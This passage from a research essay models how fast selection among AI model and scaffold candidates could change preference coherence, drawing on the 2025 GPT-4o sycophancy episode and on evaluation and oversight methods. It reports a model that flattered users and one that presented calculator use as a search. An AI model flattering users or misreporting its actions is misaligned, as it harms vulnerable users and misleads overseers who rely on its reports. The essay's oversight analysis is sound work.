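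In Mikaelson and colleagues' data, adaptability of this kind already varies. With no stated consequences, Opus 5 switched to the sure amount at 7.98 tokens when choosing for a person, 9.10 when choosing for itself, and 9.48 when choosing for another AI. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.50 in all three cases. A pension manager might prefer Opus 5's extra caution on behalf of other people, while a hedge fund that wants to maximize expected value would prefer GPT-5.6 Sol.

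Users also have a reason to value uniformity, because it lets them predict large decisions from small ones. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10 percent of a gamble's expected value for safety at $10 and 24 percent at $10 million, so a user who tested it only with small sums would have underestimated its caution with large ones. But caution that grows with the stakes can also fit a utility function, so a system can be coherent without giving users this predictability.

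### Would long tasks and trading make incoherence costly?

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose one agent avoids a fatal mistake on 99.9 percent of steps and another on 99.5 percent. On a ten-step task, they succeed 99 and 95 percent of the time, and a buyer might hardly notice the difference. On a 200-step task, they succeed 82 and 37 percent of the time, so the better agent would win most of the business.

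Some of those mistakes could come from unstable preferences. An agent might rewrite a program for speed, then for readability, then for speed again, using up steps each time, like the traveller who paid to circle between three cities. Most failures probably have more ordinary causes, such as misread files and forgotten instructions. If unstable preferences caused one fatal mistake in twenty, removing them would raise the weaker agent's success rate on 200-step tasks only from 37 to 39 percent. Long tasks are therefore a strong reason to expect selection for reliability, but a much weaker reason to expect selection for coherence.

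A scaffold can also reduce inconsistency by combining several answers. When Hägele and colleagues averaged answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging doesn't work for actions that an agent cannot undo, such as sending money, so consistency in those cases depends more on the model itself.

Consistency has both benefits and drawbacks in research. An agent that keeps changing its idea of a good result will waste experiments, but if a laboratory runs a hundred agents with identical tastes, it may get a hundred versions of the same experiment. Rabanser and colleagues also accept that taking the same steps every time may be undesirable in open-ended creative work.

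Trade between agents is the strongest case for thinking that incoherence is penalized directly, because a trading partner can profit from an agent's incoherence. Opus 5's certainty equivalent for the gamble worth 10 tokens differed by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. If it behaved the same way in real trades, another agent could buy the gamble from it in the format that produced the lower price, sell it back in the other, and gain up to 1.46 tokens a round. The same change of format made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Models on the market therefore differ in a way that trading partners could exploit.

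How much incoherence matters depends on how often anyone exploits it. Suppose half the agents in a market are vulnerable, and all the agents' profits vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 5 percent of revenue. If exploitation costs a vulnerable agent 0.1 percent of revenue, the correlation between coherence and profit is about 0.01. Replacing 0.1 with 0.01 in the formula for a correlated response gives a rise in coherence of 0.006 standard deviations per generation, or 0.3 after fifty generations. If a rival found a reliable money pump and ran it against every copy of the agent, the loss might reach 10 percent of revenue, and the correlation would be about 0.7.

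Such a strong correlation would probably not last. The owner would notice the losses and add a spending limit, or a rule against buying back what the agent had just sold. Either would stop the losses without changing the agent's preferences. None of the studies here measured losses from preference cycles in real commerce, and the low rate of cycles in the largest models suggests that opportunities to exploit them may be rare. But that rate comes from questions about parrots and property rights, and a determined counterparty would search for the cycles that do occur.

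### Larger models are not evidence of selection

*Utility Engineering* reports a positive correlation across 23 models between coherence and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This doesn't establish that developers select for coherence when they keep the models with higher scores, because larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways, including the amount of text and computation used to train them. More training could raise both knowledge and coherence without either causing the other.

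Suppose a developer trains three equally large candidates each year, picks one at random, and doubles the training budget for the next three. If coherence grows with training, every generation will be more coherent than the last, even though choosing among candidates contributed nothing. In the Price equation, the whole rise belongs to the transmission term. Choosing more often would not speed up the rise unless the budget also grew faster.

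The trend Mikaelson and colleagues found is ambiguous in the same way. They compared released models with their released successors, and they do not know which training methods made the newer ones more uniform. None of the studies covers the candidates that developers rejected, so none can show whether developers were more likely to choose the more coherent ones.

Comparisons within one family and generation are more relevant to selection, and they provide little evidence of a strong positive correlation between capability and coherence. GPT-5.4 Mini had more coherent preferences than the full-size model on Ajayi and colleagues' ladders, and Rabanser and colleagues often found smaller models at least as consistent as larger ones. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distilling a small model from a larger one may make preferences more coherent. If so, a developer could get more coherent models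 through distillation even if it selected candidates only by coding score.

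## How accurately short cycles can tell better candidates from worse

Even if coherent systems perform better, selection can favor them only as far as developers can tell which candidates are better. A laboratory that picks a new version every quarter can watch each candidate for up to three months, while one that picks every week has at most a week. The weekly laboratory collects fewer results per candidate, so its scores are noisier, and it learns nothing about what a candidate does after a month of use.

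### Noise under a fixed testing budget

The earlier formula for the yearly response, i · V / √(V·L + E), assumed that the test error E stays the same however short the generations become. Suppose instead that the developer can afford a fixed amount of testing per year. Halving the generation then halves the testing that each generation gets and doubles the variance of the error. If e is the error variance that a whole year's testing would leave, the error variance for one generation is e/L, and the formula becomes

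yearly response = i · V / √(V·L + e/L)

When a generation is long, V·L dominates, and the gain is small because the developer rarely chooses. The e/L term dominates when a generation is short, and the choices then depend mostly on luck. The product of the two terms is V·e for any L, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at L = √(e/V). The table uses i = 0.85, V = 1 and e = 0.0625, which are again illustrative values, not measurements.

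| Generations per year | Accuracy | Gain per year, fixed yearly testing budget | Gain per year, equally precise tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 12 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 1.47 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 1.64 |

The best pace is now four generations a year. Moving to fifty cuts the yearly gain from 1.20 to 0.48, because selecting with an accuracy of 0.08 is close to choosing at random.

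Cheaper testing raises the best pace, but less than proportionally. If automated evaluators made testing a hundred times cheaper, e would fall to 0.000625 and the best pace would rise to forty generations a year. The gain at that pace would be 3.8, about three times the old maximum.

Generation length has an optimum only because candidates need time to diverge. If each round produces a new range of variants, as rewriting a scaffold may do, shorter generations keep raising the yearly gain even on a fixed budget. With a variance of 0.25 among variants in each round, the yearly gain rises from 1.20 at four generations a year to about 5.8 at fifty.

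Research on product testing also favors many weak tests when ideas are plentiful. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) finds that a company with 250 million test subjects to divide among its ideas should run several orders of magnitude more tests than companies do now, each much smaller. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) cites a related result that a company should test many ideas on small samples if a few ideas are far better than the rest. Noise is therefore a poor reason to avoid very short cycles for scaffolds, though it is a good reason to avoid them for checkpoints.

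### What a short test cannot show

Adding users to a test reduces noise, but a one-week test still can't show effects that take a month to appear. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities discussed this problem. Companies compare versions of a product mainly through A/B tests, most of which last two weeks or less. A change in how a social media platform ranks posts can take about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, a one-week test captures about 15 percent of it. Detecting that 15 percent as reliably as the full effect would take about 45 times as many users.

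The experts nevertheless thought that short tests rarely point in the wrong direction. In 95 percent of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. The exceptions often involve quality. Facebook stopped applying some of its rules against clickbait and similar material to the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

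Some forms of incoherence could resemble clickbait in this respect. An assistant that adjusts its advice to the mood of each conversation may please customers for a week, but they may notice the contradictions only after acting on its advice for several months. Sigerson and colleagues expect a similar measurement problem for changes to chatbots, but their evidence comes mostly from feeds, search, advertising and streaming.

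### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees to describe how the company chose the wrong candidate. Its engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, each with a slightly different training recipe. They took the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety and A/B tested them on some users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and those given it were more likely to come back daily.

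OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and objected that it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate whatever users said. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off. But the company had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, and its other tests looked good. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

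The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI selected a sycophantic model using A/B tests that measured users' immediate approval and whether they returned daily. The sycophancy itself came from training. OpenAI's early explanation was that a new training reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had combined badly with other changes that each looked beneficial alone. In Price equation terms, training introduced the flattery through the transmission term, and tests based on much the same kind of user approval then favored it.

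The rollback removed only the most obvious part of the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But GG was sycophantic too, as chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged when he called the last couple of updates too flattering. GG's flattery survived because it was in the same model as traits OpenAI wanted, much as low fertility came with high milk yield in Holsteins.

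OpenAI did not replace GG with a less validating default model until August, when it released GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but a count of cases cannot establish how many GG caused. Altman had received warning signs in March, when people emailed him about extraordinary conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress at the time.

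The blatant flattery took three days to surface, but the subtler kind remained in the default model for more than four months. At fifty generations a year, about seventeen generations could have inherited the flaw in four months.

One case is not enough to show that expert judgment is more accurate than A/B tests. The testers were right about HH, but nobody has published how often such testers object to updates that turn out well. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behavior block a release even when the A/B results are good.

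### Scaffold changes and how developers screen them

Developers change scaffolds far more often than OpenAI updated GPT-4o, so each change gets less scrutiny. In *Claude Code Release Pulse*, Alejandro AR (2026) counted 385 versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from April 2025 to early September 2026. August 2026 had about as many versions (28) as April 2025, but thirteen times as many listed changes. Anthropic's changelog (2026) lists seven releases between October 30 and November 10, never more than three days apart.

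Most of these changes fix bugs, and a new version counts as an effective generation only if the developer chose it over an alternative. Cursor sometimes makes such choices by running A/B tests on two or more variants of its scaffold, as Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness*. One measure, also used for Composer's updates, is how much of the agent's code users keep. Cursor also has a language model read users' replies, because a user who pastes in an error message is probably less satisfied than one who moves on to the next feature. In one test, a more expensive model for summarizing earlier work made almost no difference, so Cursor dropped the idea.

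Heule and Katz do not say how many such tests Cursor runs. Sigerson and colleagues report that large online platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, so the number of tests need not limit selection. But selection in each test is weak, because picking the better of two variants gives a selection intensity of only 0.56.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates of three faulty changes in spring 2026 that illustrate how long a scaffold error can last.

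| Change to Claude Code | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, for speed | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic found the harm only when it ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic says users' early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

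The second change is the most relevant to coherence. Anthropic meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the scaffold kept deleting it on every later turn, so Claude worked with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff had all missed the bug, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour. A ten-minute consistency test would have missed it for the same reason.

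Anthropic responded with broader tests, gradual rollouts and what it calls soak periods for changes that might make Claude less capable. These precautions should improve accuracy, but some lengthen the cycle.

### How far automated evaluators relax the limit

Automated evaluation can replace much of the human effort in testing with computation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations between users and the current model, removes the last answer and has the candidate model write a new one. Other models grade the new answers for misbehavior. OpenAI can replay more conversations to make its estimates of misbehavior more precise, which corresponds to lowering e in the testing-budget formula.

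The method also makes it harder for a model to behave well only because it recognizes a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests. It classified nearly all of the tasks in some traditional evaluations as tests.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked the predictions against real use of four models. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's existing test, which was built from prompts that had caused trouble before. The median error in the predicted rates was a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, in the rate at which it used a web browser as a calculator and presented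 this as a search.

Small changes were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and in 8 of them the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change. In the 9 categories with smaller changes, it was more accurate in only 3. Short cycles mostly produce small changes, so fast selection would depend on the predictions this method makes least accurately. The method may rank candidates more accurately than it predicts their rates, because errors that affect all candidates alike would cancel out.

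OpenAI does not expect replaying conversations to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The method also simulates only a single answer, so it may miss ways in which a user and a model adapt to each other over many turns. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not improve the estimates, but those estimates concerned misbehavior visible in one answer, unlike a change of preferences from one week to the next.

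Other developers simulate the users as well. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) tries to predict the results of 40 A/B tests by having language models play users, based on data about real people's behavior. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), developers of customer-service agents ran 100 simulated cases in under ten minutes and caught faulty tool calls before any customer encountered them. But they used imitations of the tools that change records, so they could not test lasting effects.

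Simulated users can also bias the comparison between candidates. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) found that a language model playing the same person can drift into playing different people, depending on which agent it talks to. It might act like a serious athlete with one fitness assistant and like someone less active with another. A difference between the two assistants' scores could then come from the users. Running more conversations would measure that difference more precisely but would not remove the bias. Describing the simulated person in more detail reduces it.

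### More search toward a wrong target

Such biases matter more as search becomes faster. Lo and Zhao used their model of learning and search to work out what happens when the evaluator has the wrong target.

In their earlier example, a lineage chooses the first of two actions 40 percent of the time and would grow fastest if it did so 60 percent of the time. Suppose the evaluator instead rewards variants for approaching 70 percent. Lo and Zhao prove that the gap between the lineage's behavior and the evaluator's target closes exactly as fast as it would with a correct target. Generating more variants closes it faster still. The lineage therefore settles at 70 percent, and its lost growth per generation settles at

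0.6 · log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023,

compared with 0.081 at the start. More search brings the lineage to this point sooner but does not reduce the remaining loss.

In this example, the lineage passes the true optimum of 60 percent on its way from 40 to 70, so its real performance at first improves along with its score. Past 60 percent, the score keeps rising while real performance gets worse. A developer who compared test scores with real results only in the early generations would have found good agreement.

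Lo and Zhao also show that selection on real results can repair the damage if some other lineage already behaves correctly. That lineage grows faster and eventually takes over, but slowly. With a target of 70 percent, the population's lost growth eventually shrinks at a rate of 0.045 per generation, compared with 0.82 for search toward a correct target, so a tenfold reduction takes about 51 generations instead of three. A correct lineage that starts at one in ten thousand needs roughly 400 generations to become common. If the target is off by only one percentage point, a tenfold reduction takes about 5,500 generations, although the loss is then tiny.

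Lo and Zhao conclude that developers should test AI-made improvements against independent measures of real outcomes before keeping them. Their model has only two actions and a fixed target, so its numbers do not apply to real AI systems. The qualitative result probably does, because it requires only that the evaluator guides the search and that real success depends on something else.

### Selecting the appearance of consistency

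A fast test of coherence could easily measure the wrong thing. Suppose a developer asks an agent to rank the same suppliers ten times in one session, wording the request differently each time. An agent with a stable ranking will pass, but so will one that copies its first answer, even if it would rank the suppliers differently in a new session the next day.

Suppose lasting coherence and the habit of repeating answers are inherited independently and both add to a candidate's score, but the habit has four times the variance. Selection on the score then raises the habit four times as much as it raises lasting coherence. Repeating the test reduces noise and increases both gains, but neither that nor adding more candidates changes the four-to-one ratio.

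A/B tests are limited in a different way, because each user sees only their own conversations and so cannot mark a model down for telling someone else the opposite. A model that agrees with everyone may seem consistent to each user while having no stable view. Nobody seems to have tested HH for coherent preferences, but selecting for the kind of approval that favored HH could well lower coherence across users even as ratings improved.

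### Can developers correct their proxies?

Developers correct bad tests once they notice them. Public complaints exposed the problem with HH within days, and OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Cursor changed its reward after Composer started asking questions to avoid risky edits. Fast cycles also help with these corrections, because a developer who can produce a new version in a week can repair a fault that quickly too.

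More candidates can help if developers combine quick and slow tests. A laboratory could screen a hundred scaffolds by simulation, then give the best five to real users for a month while it continues building new variants. At fifty generations a year, the month's results would be for candidates about four generations old. The results would arrive too late to guide the choices made during that month, but would show whether the quick scores predict how candidates do after a month of use. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that even a few long experiments are very valuable for this purpose.

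The same experts warned that a short-term measure can stop predicting long-term results once people optimize for it. If past users who were active on day seven were usually still active on day sixty, a team might send everyone a notification every seventh day. Activity on day seven would rise, but it would no longer help the team predict activity on day sixty. Automated researchers that try thousands of changes would probably find tricks like this sooner than people do, so developers would have to repeat the long experiments as their systems changed.

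Coherence is harder to correct for than flattery because few people would notice the error. Users complained about HH within hours, but an agent that only seems consistent would give them little reason to complain. To check whether an agent is consistent, a developer would have to give it the same choices in separate sessions weeks apart, with its usual memory and tools, and compare its answers with its actions between sessions. With automation, the developer could run thousands of these tests in parallel, but each would still take weeks.

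## How strong selection could become, and what signs would show it

The formula for the yearly response combines the strictness of the choice (i), the rate at which candidates diverge (V), the length of a generation (L) and the error of the test (E). It gives the gain in the tested score. Multiplying that gain by one more number, b, turns it into a rise in coherence:

yearly rise in coherence = b · i · V / √(V·L + E)

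Here b is the average change in inherited coherence associated with one extra unit of inherited score. It relates two traits of the same candidate, unlike the heritability slope, which relates parents' traits to those of their descendants.

One unit of score is the standard deviation in quality among candidates that start from one parent and drift apart for a year at the baseline rate. One unit of coherence is the standard deviation in coherence among the same candidates. On this scale, b equals the correlation ρ in the earlier examples, so a value of 0.1 repeats the earlier guess. If the standard deviation among such candidates were 5 points on a test of preferences, a rise of 0.12 units would be 0.6 points and a rise of 1.4 units would be 7 points.

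### Four scenarios

The inputs below are illustrative, like those in the earlier tables.

| Scenario | Generations per year | Choice | V | E | b | Yearly rise in coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | Best of 3 (i = 0.85) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Faster only | 50 | Best of 3 (i = 0.85) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Faster and better | 50 | Best of 10 (i = 1.54) | 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
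| Faster and better, weak link | 50 | Best of 10 (i = 1.54) | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

Going from four generations a year to fifty raises the yearly gain in coherence by only about a third if nothing else changes. If the laboratory also doubles the variety among candidates, chooses from ten of them and tests them far more precisely, the gain is more than eleven times the baseline. Added alone to the "faster only" scenario, more precise testing triples the gain, while greater variety or a stricter choice would each nearly double it.

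Speed and precision also reinforce each other. With all three improvements but only four generations a year, coherence would rise by 0.43 units. Moving to fifty generations a year would multiply that rise by 3.2, compared with 1.4 in the baseline laboratory, because candidates a week apart differ so little that only a precise test can show which is better.

That precision would be expensive. If error variance falls in proportion to the amount of testing, the third scenario needs about a thousand times as much testing per year as the baseline, because it has 12.5 times as many rounds, 3.3 times as many candidates per round, and 25 times as much testing per candidate. Even if automated evaluators made tests a hundred times cheaper, the laboratory would still spend about ten times as much on testing as in the baseline.

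The fourth scenario has every advantage of the third except a strong link between coherence and score, and its coherence rises hardly more than the baseline's. The number of generations alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much coherence will change. At fifty generations a year, it could rise by 0.14 units or by ten times as much. It could also fall, because b can be negative. With b at −0.1, the third laboratory would lose 1.4 units of coherence a year.

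Nobody has published V, E or b for any commercial line of models. L is roughly known for a few lines, such as Claude Opus at about 0.19 years, if every version counts as a generation. Outsiders can estimate i only when a company's choice becomes public, as it did when OpenAI tried a handful of GPT-4o versions on its users. Of these, b matters most, because the yearly rise is proportional to it and even its sign is unknown.

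Scaffolds may be an exception to the warning about counting generations, because their variants need little time to diverge. If each round produced a new spread of variants as wide as the baseline's, fifty generations a year would give 1.5 units even if nothing else improved. That coherence would last only as long as the scaffold.

### Losses, limits and luck

The formula assumes that descendants keep everything their parents gained. If they instead kept 90 percent of the accumulated gain at each generation, coherence would level off. The baseline adds 0.030 units per generation and the third scenario 0.028, so the limits would be 0.30 and 0.28 units above the starting point. Models in the third scenario would reach 90 percent of their total gain in about five months, rather than the baseline's five and a half years, but they would end up no more coherent.

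This result depends on whether the loss occurs at every redesign or at a steady rate over time. Suppose a lineage loses 10 percent per quarter regardless of how many versions its developer makes. With fifty generations a year, each generation then loses less than 1 percent, and the third scenario levels off at 3.3 units. Small edits to copied weights could well cause loss at a steady rate, but new base models probably lose something at each redesign.

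Variation can also run out, because if a trait has an upper limit, models must differ less as they approach it. The formula ignores this and adds new variation at a constant rate. The largest models in *Utility Engineering* already had very few preference cycles, so by that measure there is little variation left for selection to act on. If V halved every year in the third scenario, coherence would rise by 1.4 units in the first year, 0.89 in the second and 0.54 in the third, and the total rise would level off at about 3.5 units.

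Luck may matter more than either. A developer that continues from a single winner also gets whatever coherence that winner happens to have. In the baseline, this chance variation moves coherence up or down by about one unit a year, compared with an expected rise of 0.12 from selection. More generations per year do not change the variation, because the steps become smaller as they become more frequent. The effect of selection grows in proportion to time, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of time, so selection eventually matters more. The two effects become equal after about 70 years in the baseline, 37 years in the "faster only" scenario, one year in the third scenario and more than a century in the fourth.

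Random gains and losses in coherence average out across many independent lineages. With 25 lineages, the baseline average would drift by only 0.2 units a year. But few companies build frontier models, and they borrow from one another, so there are few independent lineages. If one company's models became more coherent over two years, that would be only weak evidence of selection, even if nobody had trained them for coherence.

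### Six signs and how to measure them

Evidence that selection is getting stronger would have to come from inside the development process. The time between generations, the number of candidate models and the decisions humans make indicate how much opportunity there is for selection. Comparing coherence across sibling models, generations and settings indicates whether selection is making systems more coherent.

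| Sign | Measurement | Threshold for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter generation intervals | Average age of the parent version when its successor enters use inside the company, within one lineage | Under 30 days, with rival candidates in every round |
| More candidates per choice | Number of finished candidates tested for each one kept | Ten or more |
| Fewer human decisions | Share of choices between candidates that no person reviews before the next round begins | More than half |
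| Chosen candidates more coherent than rejected siblings | Average difference in coherence, in standard deviations, over many choices | 0.1 or more, and clearly above zero |
| Coherence passing from parent to descendant | Share of a difference between parents that remains between their descendants | 90 percent or more per generation |
| Coherence rising where nobody trained for it | Change on hidden tests in settings outside the training tasks, compared with unselected lines | A lead over the unselected lines that chance would produce less than one time in twenty |

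The thresholds are judgments based on the scenarios, and a laboratory could reasonably set them elsewhere. The threshold for inheritance has the clearest basis. At 90 percent retention, the lead can grow to as much as ten times the gain from one generation, compared with twice that gain at 50 percent. An average sibling difference of 0.1 standard deviations is a little below what the third scenario predicts.

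One sign alone should not cause much alarm. Cursor's Composer gets a new checkpoint every five hours, far below the 30-day threshold, but the checkpoints have no rivals, so there is hardly any selection. A laboratory could also choose among a hundred candidates each week without making its models more coherent, if its choices were unrelated to coherence. A lineage that crosses the thresholds for intervals, candidates, siblings and inheritance together would be worrying, because the effects multiply.

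Human decisions are the hardest sign to count, because a person who approves whichever candidate has the top score adds nothing to the test. It would help to record how often reviewers overrule the score as well as how often they review candidates. When people at OpenAI decided to release the flattering GPT-4o update, they followed the A/B results despite their expert testers' misgivings. Reviewers matter for coherence because they weigh several qualities at once and may weigh them differently next month. An automated evaluator can apply the same score fifty times a year, which would let even a slight bias toward coherence accumulate.

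### Comparing siblings

Comparing siblings separates the effect of selection from the effects of larger models and of direct training for consistency. Siblings are candidates that start from the same parent and have the same size, data and amount of computation. They differ only in small ways, such as the random order of their training examples or one setting in the recipe.

Suppose the parent scores 60 on a test of coherence and its four descendants score 62, 65, 67 and 70, an average of 66. The developer keeps the one that scored 67, because it writes the best code. Coherence has risen by 7 points. Six of those points come from training that all four descendants shared, and belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. The remaining point comes from the developer's choice. A larger model or a new consistency reward would have raised the average of all four, so neither can explain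 why the chosen model scored above that average.

One round proves nothing, since the sibling that scored 65 could just as easily have won, so researchers should average the results over many rounds. If only some siblings received consistency training, researchers should compare each winner with siblings trained with the same recipe. Otherwise they would mistake the success of a recipe for an advantage of coherence itself.

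Detecting selection for coherence would take many rounds. In the third scenario, the winner would be about 0.15 standard deviations more coherent than its rejected siblings on average, but single comparisons would vary by about 1.05 standard deviations. The average would reach twice its standard error only after about 190 choices, or nearly four years at fifty a year. Researchers could cut this to a little over a year by testing every candidate and calculating the correlation between coherence and score within each group of siblings. In the baseline, with three candidates a quarter, the same method would take about a century, even if the coherence test had no error.

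A laboratory that kept its rejected candidates could detect strong selection fairly soon. Weak selection would be almost impossible to detect in a single lineage, so finding no evidence of selection after ten rounds would give very little reason to think there was none.

Researchers could estimate b without waiting for commercial models to pass through hundreds of rounds. They could train several hundred small sibling models at once and score them on coding and coherence, though small models might differ from large ones. Testing agents already archived from scaffold experiments would take even fewer resources. For example, researchers could give a preference test to every agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, although this would measure only the coherence that scaffolds add.

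To see how selection adds up over several generations, a developer would need a control line, like the Holsteins that the University of Minnesota left unselected. In each round, the developer would pick one sibling from the control line at random and train it further with the same data and rewards as the selected line. Scale and direct training would affect both lines equally, so a growing gap between them would be due to selection or luck. The developer would need several control lines to rule out luck. Few developers would pay for that with frontier models, but it is feasible with scaffolds or small models.

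### What is visible today

Outsiders can track generation intervals only roughly, through release dates. METR had better dates for its assessment of Anthropic. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one of the most useful was the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. Such dates exist even for models the company never released, and they mark when a model can start helping to build its successor. A public list of these dates, with each model's parent, would answer most of the questions about L.

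Evidence on the number of candidates is indirect. According to Brinsa, an Anthropic researcher told METR that coding up a single idea used to take a day or two, so staff skipped some experiments, but that with AI help they now test many more ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that its researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments. This suggests that V is rising at both companies. But more experiments don't necessarily mean more candidates, since ten times as many small experiments may still lead to a single training run. Neither company has said how many finished models it chooses among.

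AI companies report that people still make the main decisions. OpenAI says its staff choose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and make the final decisions on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some components of AI research are becoming automated, but that humans remain involved and there is no significant end-to-end acceleration. Anthropic reports that Claude leads about a quarter of the work and does none of it fully autonomously. None of these sources gives the share of choices between candidates that a person reviews. That share could fall well before the broader measures change, because comparing test scores is easy to automate.

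There is nothing to observe yet for siblings, inheritance or untrained coherence. Researchers can give preference tests to released models, but each of these was chosen over siblings that its company did not release, so even a perfect test of every released model would leave b unknown.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on November 30, 2026, explains how developers use AI to build AI and what evidence would help governments and the public keep track. It warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. It also notes that as AI systems do more of the work, each generation shapes the next more. In the Price equation, this influence falls under transmission. An AI system that writes its successor's training data influences that successor even if there were no rival systems to choose from, so evidence of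 growing influence is not by itself evidence of selection.

The most specific public proposal for company reporting is *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026 by GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance. It recommends placing auditors inside frontier AI companies and requiring the companies to report the extent of automation, the pace of progress, how they allocate research spending, and whether and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. The last item would provide much of the information needed to check the sign about human decisions. Auditors could use the spending figures to see whether testing is growing as fast as the number of versions. To learn whether selection favors coherence, they would also need the rejected candidates, or at least their test results.

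Even if researchers agree on what to measure, they may not remain able to measure it. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, records disagreement over how far automation could go and identifies new evidence that could clarify its trajectory. Sixteen months after the workshop, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. If models become too capable for a test, E rises. The sibling comparison also becomes less sensitive, because the score it uses no longer separates good candidates from better ones.

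### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

One company has already written down a threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives two ways to cross it. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Alternatively, AI progress could undergo "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

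1. Anthropic observes or expects aggregate capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without them.
2. Automation of research or engineering is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

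Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one year. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At twice that rate, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling an input doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

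In August 2026, the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company still considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

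METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by that date. Other estimates from the same autumn were also close to the threshold. Mowshowitz notes that the documentation for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. Cotra reports that by early November, Anthropic had written in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's separate assessment of the period up to October estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before.

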